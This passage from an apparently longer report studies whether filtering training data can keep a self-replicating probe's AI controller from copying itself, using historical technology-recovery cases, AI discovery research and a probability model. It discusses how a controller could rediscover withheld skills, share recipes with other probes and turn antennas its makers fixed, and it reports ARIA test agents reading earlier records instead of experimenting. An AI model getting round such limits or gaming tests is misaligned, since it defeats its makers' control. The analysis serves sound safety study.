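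According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Replication is an awkward case because it is a narrow behaviour that draws on broad fields, including mining, metallurgy, chemistry, robotics and computing. A probe that explores, mines and repairs itself needs most of that knowledge even if it never replicates.

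The narrowest option is to remove everything written about self-replicating machines from the training data, including the work of von Neumann, Laing and Freitas. This would be fairly easy because the literature is small and has a distinctive vocabulary. But it would probably achieve little, because a controller that knew how to run a factory and knew that cells divide could independently think of building another factory.

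The broadest option is to remove all knowledge of manufacturing. This would leave a much larger gap in what the controller knows, but the controller couldn't maintain its own workshop. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes a similar problem with chemistry. Removing everything a model knows about high-school chemistry might prevent it from working out something dangerous, but would probably remove far too much. Removing metallurgy from a mining probe would pose the same problem.

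A more promising target is a single process that copying requires and the mission doesn't. Chip-making is the obvious candidate, if the probe carries enough spare chips to last the mission. The filter would remove text on growing pure crystals, adding dopants and etching circuits. But chip-making overlaps with subjects the mission needs. Solar cells also use doped silicon, and a controller that has to diagnose radiation damage in its computers needs to understand how a transistor works. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a strict filter would do the most damage to the AI's knowledge of these neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford's method should do less damage, since it can remove a sentence about etching and keep the rest of a useful article.

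Chip-making vocabulary would also be hard to filter. A word list worked reasonably well for O'Brien and colleagues because biologists use many terms that rarely occur elsewhere. But chip-makers use words such as "mask", "wafer", "etch" and "furnace", which also turn up in articles about medicine, baking, printmaking and heating. A word list would either miss much of the chip-making material or delete many unrelated articles, so the probes' makers would need a classifier that judged words in context.

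A filtered controller would probably notice that something was missing. Rathi and Radford found that the internal activity of their filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well as that of an unfiltered model, but the filtered models were much worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. They had apparently come to represent medicine as unfamiliar. A controller might similarly recognize that a whole subject was unfamiliar without knowing what the subject contained.

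The makers would also have to check that the filter had worked, and a multiple-choice test would not be enough. They could give the controller a workshop and ask it to produce a chip, but a failure would show only that it couldn't do so in the time and with the help available. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that their own attempts to restore knowledge set only a lower bound on what a better attempt might recover. A test before launch might last a few years, while Freitas's probe would spend a thousand years at its first stop.

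## How have people recovered technology that others kept from them?

Governments and laboratories have often kept a technology to themselves while rivals tried to work it out, and some of these efforts lasted longer than the few years a test before launch might take. The rivals described here were all people who had the support of a society, so their results are only indirect evidence about a controller alone at another star.

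### A design from public information

By the spring of 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons, China was about to become the fifth, and Pentagon officials wanted to know how easily others could follow. To find out, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, which designed American weapons in Livermore, California, hired three physicists, D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden, and asked them to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources. They had only recently finished their PhDs and had little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The "nth country" in the project's name was the unknown country that would be the last to get the bomb.

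Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how the students worked. They began in the university library, where they found a lot of material that the United States had released to promote civilian nuclear power. To run a test, they wrote a description of it and sent it through an intermediary to experienced weapon designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. They submitted a final design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. They then toured government agencies and research institutions to lecture about it. They didn't learn whether the design was any good until after the last talk, when a Livermore designer told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as Hiroshima.

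That was an expert's opinion of a design on paper. No one built or tested the weapon. The three physicists also got most of their answers about tests from people who already knew how such weapons behaved. A real nth country would have had to build the apparatus, get it to work, and decide whether to believe the readings.

Dobson thought their big advantage over the wartime scientists was that "we knew it could work". The experiment is good evidence that a few people can recover a withheld design if they understand the underlying science and know that a solution exists. Nautilus concludes that the real obstacle for a new nuclear power was getting the nuclear material, and the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003) also calls this the most significant barrier. This is a reason for a probe's makers to withhold a part or material rather than rely on withholding the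 design. However, a builder also needs knowledge that a finished design doesn't provide.

### What a written account leaves out

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not fully put into words, and perhaps cannot. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would teach someone else to ride. Much of what this report calls process skill is tacit, which is why people learn trades through apprenticeships.

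In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how the technique for building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running early in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built one of the simpler models could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

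Collins met no one who had built the laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited or telephoned someone with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them, and many had to do so several times. Two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one failed. Another group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work, and they gave up because they could not explain why.

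Rivalry was partly to blame. No one told Collins that another laboratory had refused them a visit outright, but some scientists answered only what they were asked, which is a mild form of withholding. A visitor who didn't know what mattered would not think to ask about it.

The experts didn't always know what mattered either. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a laser with a large, heavy capacitor. The circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how long the wire between them can be, so someone working from it would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode is then too long, and the laser fails. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

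Experts could also wrongly believe that something was essential. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. But another British laboratory made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory made one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

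The banister rail illustrates a risk of withholding a process skill. The makers of a probe might leave out precision machining because they believe a copy can't be built without it, and the controller might then discover a way to do so. The makers can't learn this by asking their own engineers, who learned to build probes with precision machining. They would have to have a team try to build one without it.

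Collins acknowledges that the field he chose was untypical because it was so new that few scientists had learned the relevant skills in their training. But delays can be much longer than the year or two that the laboratories he studied needed. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes attempts to measure the "quality factor" of sapphire, roughly how slowly a vibration in it dies away. Western scientists first repeated the Russian measurements in the summer of 1999, about 20 years after they were made. Western groups had been trying for only some of that time, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

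### Could people "uninvent" a weapon?

A technology that depends on skills people teach in person could disappear if they stop teaching them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, apply this idea to nuclear weapons, which the Nth Country physicists had seemed to find accessible. They argue that if people stopped designing them and no new generation learned how, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent much of the technology.

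One of their arguments draws on the original wartime project. The physicists expected producing the nuclear material to be the hard part. According to an anecdote in The Independent, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

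MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer models were only approximations, and that they relied on judgement acquired by working beside experienced colleagues. Many of them had a reason to say this, because they wanted weapons tests to continue. But laboratory members who favoured a test ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge.

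The history of later weapons programmes is the most useful part for thinking about probes, because some of those programmes had a lot of help. The dates in the table come from MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article.

| Country | Start | First successful test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None from an earlier programme |
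| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | People who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known attempt to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Limited Soviet help |

The Soviet and British teams both tried to copy the American atomic bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people but turned out to need many times that number. He later said that a spy's information had not substantially reduced the volume of experiments. The British had more than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos. In 1944 they planned a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, for reactors as well as weapons. By the start of 1952 the whole programme employed over 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000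 of them worked on the bomb.

These figures don't isolate the time it takes to recover a skill, because each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, and some spent far more money and effort than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi are careful about this, and they also report evidence against their own argument. As far as they could establish, every one of these countries succeeded in its first test. If the knowledge were as local and as hard to pass on as the strongest version of their argument implies, some should have failed.

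MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that a modern team still needs skilled people, even if it can buy machines that do what once took skilled hands. Their example is Iraq, which started a well-funded nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1970s and bought a lot of specialized equipment and software abroad, but still had no weapon in 1991. An Israeli air raid and some intercepted purchases had slowed the programme, but international inspectors later found that it had also been short of skilled people.

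The case for uninvention is reasonable, with some large qualifications. Everyone would still know that the weapons were possible, and some of the skills would survive in related industries, such as nuclear power. A cruder weapon might also need much less skill, but we can't tell from the history because every well-documented programme aimed for something more sophisticated. Lost skills may also be recoverable. Archaeologists have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools, although they can't be certain that they use the same methods as the original makers.

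Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. On Earth that would take determined governments many years, but a probe leaves such a system behind at launch.

### Copying a bomber from the bomber

A controller would travel inside a working example of the technology, an advantage that neither the Nth Country physicists nor Khariton had. The best-known historical parallel is the Tu-4, a Soviet aircraft. Near the end of the Second World War, several American B-29s, the most advanced bombers of their day, came down in Soviet territory, and the Soviet government kept them. Stalin then ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to put aside his own heavy bomber and make an exact copy of the B-29.

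Tupolev had three aircraft. His engineers took one apart, kept one intact as a reference, and used the third for training and test flights, according to the Warfare History Network. CBS News reports that thousands of people at 900 factories and research institutes worked on the project 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, under threat of exile to Siberia if they failed. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 detailed drawings. The first copy flew in May 1947, roughly two years after Stalin's order.

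The Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 could examine its parts but often lacked the means to make them. The aluminium sheet came in thicknesses based on the inch, which metric Soviet mills didn't produce. According to The National Interest's *B-29 Bomber*, the mills had to produce new gauges, while other teams devised many components from scratch. The Americans had also used alloys that were new to the Soviet engineers, who had to reproduce them and then get factories to make them in quantity. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* points out that the engineers did not copy the engines, but used a Soviet design with cylinders similar to those of an American engine that Soviet factories already built under licence.

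Building the B-29 had required a national revolution in engineering and manufacturing in the United States, and Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that copying it required another in the Soviet Union. Tupolev's team didn't have to decide what to build and could check each part against an original, but they still had to learn how to make the parts.

The Soviet Union took two years to copy the bomber and four to copy the bomb. Its existing capabilities probably explain more of that difference than its having an example of the bomber but only a description of the bomb. It already had an aircraft industry, and Tupolev was designing a comparable bomber when Stalin interrupted him, but it had almost no nuclear industry. The difference in time is therefore poor evidence that an example teaches more than a description.

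### Do withheld ideas always come back?

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific discoveries typically have more than one discoverer. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. Merton added that rivals would also have made many of the discoveries credited to one person if they had not dropped the work when they heard the news. If he was right, keeping an idea secret only delays its discovery by someone else.

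The cases in this section offer him some support. Physicists in Britain, France and the Soviet Union all considered an atomic bomb early in the Second World War. Collins mentions in a footnote that a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced type of TEA laser.

However, a list of multiple discoveries leaves out the ideas that no one found. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas to find, and two scientists each have an independent 10 percent chance of finding any one of them. On average, 10 ideas will be found by both, 180 by only one, and 810 by neither. A historian who looked only at the 10 shared discoveries might conclude that ideas are bound to be found, even though most were missed. We can't count the ideas that no one has found, so we can't use the historical record to estimate how likely a given idea is to be rediscovered.

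According to the same footnote in Collins, the simpler type of TEA laser, which people could build in a few days, seems not to have occurred to the British and French laboratories. The Canadians who did think of it had built theirs despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not possibly work.

Merton's discoverers were also not fully independent of one another, because scientists of the same period read the same journals, use similar instruments, and worry about the same problems. Darwin and Wallace, for example, had both read Malthus on population. A controller whose makers had filtered its reading would share much less background with the people who first had the idea, so Merton's pattern is a poor guide to what it would rediscover. There is separate, direct evidence on how well AI systems make discoveries of their own.

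### How a probe's position differs

The controller would share at least part of Dobson's advantage. It would know that a probe can be built, because it would be running one. It might not know that a factory small enough to travel can build a copy of itself, but living cells would suggest that self-copying is possible in principle.

A working example would help the probe's controller more than one helped Collins's unlucky group, because when their exact copy of a laser failed, the original was in someone else's laboratory. The controller could put a failed pump next to a working one and swap parts until it found the fault. It could repeat this many times, and a 20-year delay, as with the sapphire measurements, would hardly matter to a probe with centuries to spare.

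A probe's controller would have no one to visit or telephone. That would make learning slower but not impossible, because the first people to master any technique had no teacher either. The Canadians got their laser to work by trial and error, and even afterwards one of them had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A controller willing to experiment could also succeed, even if it understood its results little better than they did.

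As a rough estimate, if the British weapon's staff averaged 500 over the five years, half its final size, the work took about 2,500 person-years. A controller whose robots could together do the work of ten such people would need 250 years to do as much, or 25 years if they could do the work of a hundred. Both are well short of the thousand years that Freitas's factory spends at its first stop, so on these numbers a missing process skill of that difficulty would delay a determined controller but not stop it.

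But the calculation leaves out everyone who supplied the British team. The team could order furnaces, instruments, chemicals and electronics from the rest of the economy, just as Tupolev could call on 900 factories and an American laboratory could buy a banister rail. A controller would have only the machines aboard the probe and whatever those machines could make. None of the historical copiers worked under that restriction, so their success is little evidence of whether a controller could succeed. Their record should therefore discourage makers who withhold only a design much more than makers who withhold an industrial base.

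A line of probes would also be less likely to lose skills in the way MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. A human skill can be lost when the last person who practises it dies, and each newcomer has to learn it slowly. A controller could store the settings and movements that finally produced a good part and pass them to its offspring in a file. The offspring might have to adjust them, because their machines would differ a little from the parent's, but this might take an afternoon even if the first probe had needed 250 years to recover the skill.

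## Could an AI work out what it was never taught?

A controller has to work out what it was never taught by reasoning and experiment, and people disagree about how far reasoning alone could take it. Withholding knowledge would hardly slow down a very intelligent machine if it could infer almost anything from a few observations. But if it needed long series of experiments, the delay could be considerable, and the probe's makers could lengthen it by also leaving out equipment.

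### The falling apple

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, uses a short story to make the case for reasoning. He imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and people of Einstein's ability are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, one per second, and each flicker carries one bit. They stop after a month and a half, when about 4.2 million bits have arrived. People work out that the bits form a grid, and that the grid is probably a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More grids follow at ten-year intervals and show how the objects move. By the fifth grid, people can predict almost exactly what they will see.

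Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

The claim rests on the fact that one bit of observation can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. This means n bits can narrow them down by a factor of up to 2ⁿ. Suppose the laws of physics fit into a computer program 8,000 bits long. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, so 8,000 perfectly informative bits could pick out the right one, and a webcam frame can contain millions of bits. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives more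 weight to the shorter ones. No real machine could do this, because it takes infinite computing power. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that repeated information adds nothing, and that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that the frames leave far too many theories open. An apple that speeds up as it falls is consistent with Newton's law of gravity, but the camera could also be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert the same pull on everything, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Explaining the fall by the attraction between masses requires an unseen object about ten trillion trillion times as massive as anything in the picture. A reasoner that prefers simple explanations would count this against Newton.

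A video of two apples would make matters worse, because they fall side by side without visibly moving towards each other. Newton's law predicts an attraction between them, but titotal puts it at about two trillionths of a newton for small apples half a metre apart. In ten seconds it would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. (titotal gives a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes about ten billion times as hard. To measure this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

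Evidence for general relativity is even harder to find. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) notes that the theory explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. Its first successful prediction was that starlight passing the Sun bends twice as much as in a Newtonian estimate, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919. titotal adds that the pictures of an apple and grass in the reply are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently deduced relativity from these pictures would therefore be wrong about the world they show.

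Part of this disagreement is about what counts as finding a theory. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, while titotal asks whether the AI could know it was the right one. titotal agrees that the laws of physics are short and that a superintelligence could handle the mathematics. titotal has the better argument on whether three frames could identify the right theory. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story have to make major changes to their theory when the third grid arrives. Before they build anything in the aliens' world, they read the aliens' physics papers and trick someone there into mixing chemicals for them.

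A probe's controller would be in a much better position than an AI with three frames of video, and titotal concedes that any real AI would be. The controller would know physics at launch, because it couldn't navigate or repair the probe otherwise, and it could run its own experiments.

### Principles, designs and processes

A controller may need to find a principle as well as a design and a process skill. One such principle is that a dopant such as phosphorus makes silicon conduct electricity better. To make a transistor, the controller would then need a design that puts the doped silicon where it will act as a switch, and a process that works millions of times over.

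Reasoning helps most with the principle. A controller that knew quantum mechanics could in theory calculate what phosphorus does to silicon without having read about it. It could also test designs in a simulation, if the simulation was accurate. But the process depends on the impurities in the local ore and the hot spots in one particular furnace, which the controller can discover only by measuring them.

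The number of trials could vary enormously, depending on how much each one reveals. Suppose a process has ten settings with ten possible values each, and only one of the ten billion combinations works. By Yudkowsky's limit, 34 yes-or-no answers could be enough to find it, because 2³⁴ is about 17 billion. But every answer would have to eliminate half of the remaining combinations, and a failed batch eliminates just one. At one batch a day, trying them all would take about 27 million years. If the controller could measure the effect of each setting separately, it would need at most 100 batches, or a little over three months.

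This is why titotal insists on isolating variables. Yudkowsky's limit assumes the best possible observations, but a controller has only the observations its instruments allow. If a microscope shows the controller that a crystal cracked because it cooled too quickly, the controller can change the cooling and keep everything else the same. Makers who withhold a process skill could therefore make it much slower to recover by also withholding the instruments for that process. But this raises the problem of repair again, because the controller needs many of the same instruments to find faults.

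Some researchers doubt that language models could find a new principle. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes a position paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Zahavy grants that models can deduce conclusions from given rules, find patterns in data, and choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient. He argues that they can't invent a kind of explanation that no one has put into words. His example is again general relativity. Before Einstein, Newton's theory had only one known failure, the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed that on an undiscovered planet. Zahavy thinks a system that learns by reducing its errors would also have blamed a planet. Einstein started by imagining what a falling person would feel, and Zahavy thinks imagining this depends on having a body.

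Even if Zahavy is right, his argument would do little to protect a probe's makers. Making chips doesn't require a revolution in physics, and a workshop produces plenty of errors to learn from, such as cracked crystals and short circuits. A probe with robot arms and sensors also has something like a body. His argument supports withholding a deep principle, but the makers could hardly do that when the controller has to understand its own electronics.

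### AI models trained only on old text

Researchers could test Zahavy's claim by training a model only on text written before a certain date and then asking it to work out something people discovered later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 would not be a fair test because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their field and ask models to solve them. But a model that has read about the original discovery might recognize it anyway, much as GPT-3.5 recognized Paris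 from a list of distances.

That leaves training from scratch. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe what they believe is the largest model of this kind. It has 13 billion weights, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They propose testing whether it can come up with later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, and the 1942 patent for photocopying. They report no results from such a test.

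Levine and colleagues did test programming, which can't have been in talkie's training text because digital computers didn't exist in 1930. They showed their models a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than equivalent models trained on web text, and solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and correctly wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this may show that it understands inverse functions. One changed character is weak evidence of that, but the models did improve steadily as they got larger.

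Keeping later text out was difficult. An earlier version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The larger version can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Later facts can get in through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious way for later text to enter the training data in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained a model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, most of it from Harvard's library. The catalogue could list a journal or other series under the year it began, so volumes published after 1913 passed the date filter. The researchers traced two leaks to such volumes, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

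Luo and colleagues then asked several of these models about 1,744 historical events. Under the strict standard, a model had to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The looser standard, shown in brackets in the table, didn't require the year.

| Model | Last year of text | Events before that date recalled | Events after that date recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
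| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |

The low scores in the last column do not prove that later facts were kept out. Talkie scores 0.0 percent under the strict standard even though its developers know that facts about the Second World War got into its training data. A model that can recall only a third of the events from its own period could easily fail to recall the few later facts it has learned. The makers of a filtered controller would have the same problem, because a low score on a test of forbidden knowledge could mean either that the filter worked or that the controller is bad at recalling facts.

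GPT-1900 also shows how much care a fair test takes. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version's training data includes some text from after 1900, so the developer started again from a version trained without it. The developer then trained that version on pre-1900 physics texts to prepare it for a final stage of training aimed at discovery.

These models are much weaker than anything that could run a probe. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about the year 2026, described a world of railways and steamships that cross the Atlantic in ten days. If a model like this failed to discover general relativity, we would learn little about what a capable controller could do. We would learn much more from a success, provided the researchers could rule out leaks. Even then, a model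 trained on text up to 1911 would have had most of the ingredients, because it would have read about special relativity, curved geometry and Mercury's orbit. It would be like a controller whose makers had removed one subject but kept related ones.

Tests set in invented worlds avoid the problem of old text, because no training text can contain rules that the researchers made up. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, gives AI agents imaginary instruments and asks them to discover the hidden rules of a simulated world by designing experiments. In early runs, the agents could sometimes see the records of previous attempts, and ARIA found that some tried to read those instead of doing experiments. A controller trying to recover a missing recipe might likewise start by searching every file on the probe for traces of it.

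### What AI systems can discover now

AI systems have made the clearest progress in mathematics. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that systems at Google DeepMind solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including two that had been unsolved for 56 years. The systems combined language models with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Mathematics suits this approach because an AI can try thousands of ideas and reject the bad ones using only a computer.

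They also do well on physics problems that have a definite answer. According to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems, and in some cases where it disagreed with the experts, the experts were wrong. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes an audit by researchers at Yale University and elsewhere of 250 answers marked wrong on physics tests. Only 12 contained errors in physics. John Sous, a Yale physicist, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but says it is "not clear yet" whether it can run research from start to finish.

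Open questions in physics are harder to judge. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, developed with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports mixed reactions, including criticism of problems the AI had introduced. Science 2.0 argues that computation alone cannot settle such a question, because a mathematically flawless theory can still describe a universe other than ours. Checking can also take far longer than writing. Sky News Arabia mentions a physics paper that two AI models drafted within hours but people took weeks to verify.

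Recovering a withheld skill is easier than this kind of research in one way, because the goal is obvious. The physicist Suvrat Raju thinks current models lack the taste to choose a question worth studying, but a controller that had run out of spare chips wouldn't have to choose one. It could also easily tell whether it had succeeded, since a chip either works or doesn't. Testing would be the hard part, because each test takes material, equipment and time.

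Laboratory work is therefore better evidence than mathematics, although there is less of it. At Yale, Logan Wright's team sets up experiments in which machines control every input and output, then lets an AI run the machines. In one, Anthropic's model Claude fires laser pulses of different shapes at rubidium atoms and collects the results. The News International reports that the system can do in one night what would take a person a week, but that such experiments will probably stay within narrow areas.

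A probe's factory would suit an AI experimenter even better. With no people on board, the makers have to connect every furnace, valve and sensor to the controller, which gives it an automated laboratory. But the Yale physicists chose the experiment and provided working lasers. A controller without a suitable laser would have to build one first, and measuring quickly wouldn't help if each crystal needed a week to cool. At that pace, one furnace could still complete about 52,000 batches in a thousand years. That would be more than enough if the controller could adjust one setting at a time, but far too few if it had to try ten billion combinations blindly.

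### Withholding as a delay

A controller that keeps trying a task will probably succeed eventually, unless the task is impossible. The makers therefore need to know how long withholding know-how is likely to delay that success, and a simple model shows what the delay depends on.

Let h be the chance that one probe recovers the missing know-how in any given year. Its chance of failing that year is 1 − h. If N probes each try for T years, and every attempt is independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − h) multiplied by itself NT times. For small values of h, this is very close to e^(−hNT), so the chance of at least one success is:

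1 − e^(−hNT)

The table gives this chance when h is one in a million.

| Probes | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | almost 100% |

A single probe would take a million years on average to work out how to replicate, but a fleet of a thousand would have its first success after about a thousand years on average. One success is enough to defeat the safeguard, because that probe can start making copies and pass the know-how on to them. To keep the risk below 1 percent for a thousand probes over 10,000 years, the makers would have to reduce h, the chance per year that a given probe works it out, to about one in a billion.

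A constant value of h is a simplification. A controller learns from its failures, so its chances may improve as its notes accumulate, or get worse once it has tried its best ideas. A skill may also require the controller to master several steps in order. Suppose one task has a single step that takes 1,000 years on average, and another has five steps that average 200 years each, for the same total. The chance of finishing within the first century is 9.5 percent for the single step and only about 0.02 percent for the five. Within 3,000 years, the five-step task is more likely to be finished, at 99.9 percent compared with 95 percent. A long chain of difficult steps therefore protects well only on a short mission.

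### Identical controllers

The model also assumes that the probes succeed or fail independently. This is doubtful if they all carry the same controller, because identical machines in similar situations may try the same things in the same order.

Suppose there are 100,000 possible recipes for a furnace lining, only one works, and each takes a year to test. A single probe would need about 50,000 years on average, and so would a thousand probes that worked through the list in the same order. If they divided the list among themselves, each would have 100 recipes to test, and one of them would find the working recipe within 100 years.

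Identical controllers may also share a blind spot. If there is a 50 percent chance that none of them could ever think of the necessary idea, the chance that any probe succeeds can't exceed 50 percent, however many probes there are and however long they try. This gives the makers a reason to use the same controller in every probe, although they couldn't be sure in advance that the blind spot existed.

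Real probes with the same controller would still come to behave differently, because they would find different ores and suffer different breakdowns. A controller could also vary its behaviour deliberately, without contacting another probe. If it guessed that other probes' controllers were working on the same problem, it could choose recipes at random or start at a point in the list set by its serial number.

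### Why no one knows the odds

No one has measured h for any manufacturing skill, and small values are almost impossible to measure. If 100 controllers spent ten years in test workshops and none succeeded, the makers could conclude from those 1,000 controller-years only that h was probably below about three in a thousand, by the same reasoning as for the escaping microbes. If h were three in a thousand, a fleet of 1,000 independent probes would have its first success in about four months on average. To show that h was below one in a million, the makers would need about three million controller-years without a success.

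They could test faster by running controllers at high speed in a simulated workshop. But a simulation contains only the chemistry and materials its designers know about, so it would leave out any shortcut they had overlooked, such as a local version of the banister rail that served as a laser's electrodes.

The uncertainty about h matters more than anything else in the model. With a thousand independent probes over 10,000 years, at least one success is practically certain if h is one in 10,000 or one in a million. The chance falls to about 9.5 percent if h is one in 100 million, and to about 0.1 percent if it is one in 10 billion. Makers who considered these four values equally likely would estimate about a 52 percent chance of at least one probe succeeding, but that figure mostly reflects their ignorance of h. They would do better to withhold something whose difficulty they could estimate,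 such as a process with many steps that engineers have repeatedly failed to simplify.

### How one success could spread

In the example with a thousand probes, the first success comes after about a thousand years, but each of the other probes would still need a million years on average to succeed alone. The successful controller could spare them that wait by sending its recipe by radio, which would reach a probe 100 light-years away in a century. A ship travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would take 10,000 years to deliver it.

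The receivers would have to adjust the recipe to their own machines, as a probe's offspring would, but they wouldn't be starting from nothing. Probes could also cooperate before any had succeeded, by reporting which recipes had failed so the others could skip them.

Probes could share knowledge by radio, but not equipment such as chips or a furnace, so a fleet that lacked both would still have to build the equipment at every star. The makers could try to stop probes from messaging each other by fixing each antenna to point at home, but a controller that can repair an antenna can probably turn it. Leaving out the transmitter would be more effective, but then the probe could never report what it had found.

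## Is withholding know-how sturdier than goals or hardware checks?

Withholding know-how works only if the controller can't figure out what is missing, so it may just delay a capable controller. The other ways to limit copying can fail too. A goal-based limit lasts only as long as the controller's goals stay the same, and the controller may be able to alter a hardware check or leave it out of the copies it builds.

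Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for today's AI models in *Position*. They argue that developers should treat capability control, which sets hard limits on what a model can do, as a separate goal from alignment, which tries to make a model follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context because a request that is fine in a classroom may be dangerous elsewhere. People exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational.

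A goal of restraint also leaves room for interpretation. Suppose the makers tell the controller to build another probe only if the mission requires one. After an accident that destroyed half its instruments, the controller might sincerely conclude that the mission did require one. It still couldn't build one if the probe lacked a necessary furnace.

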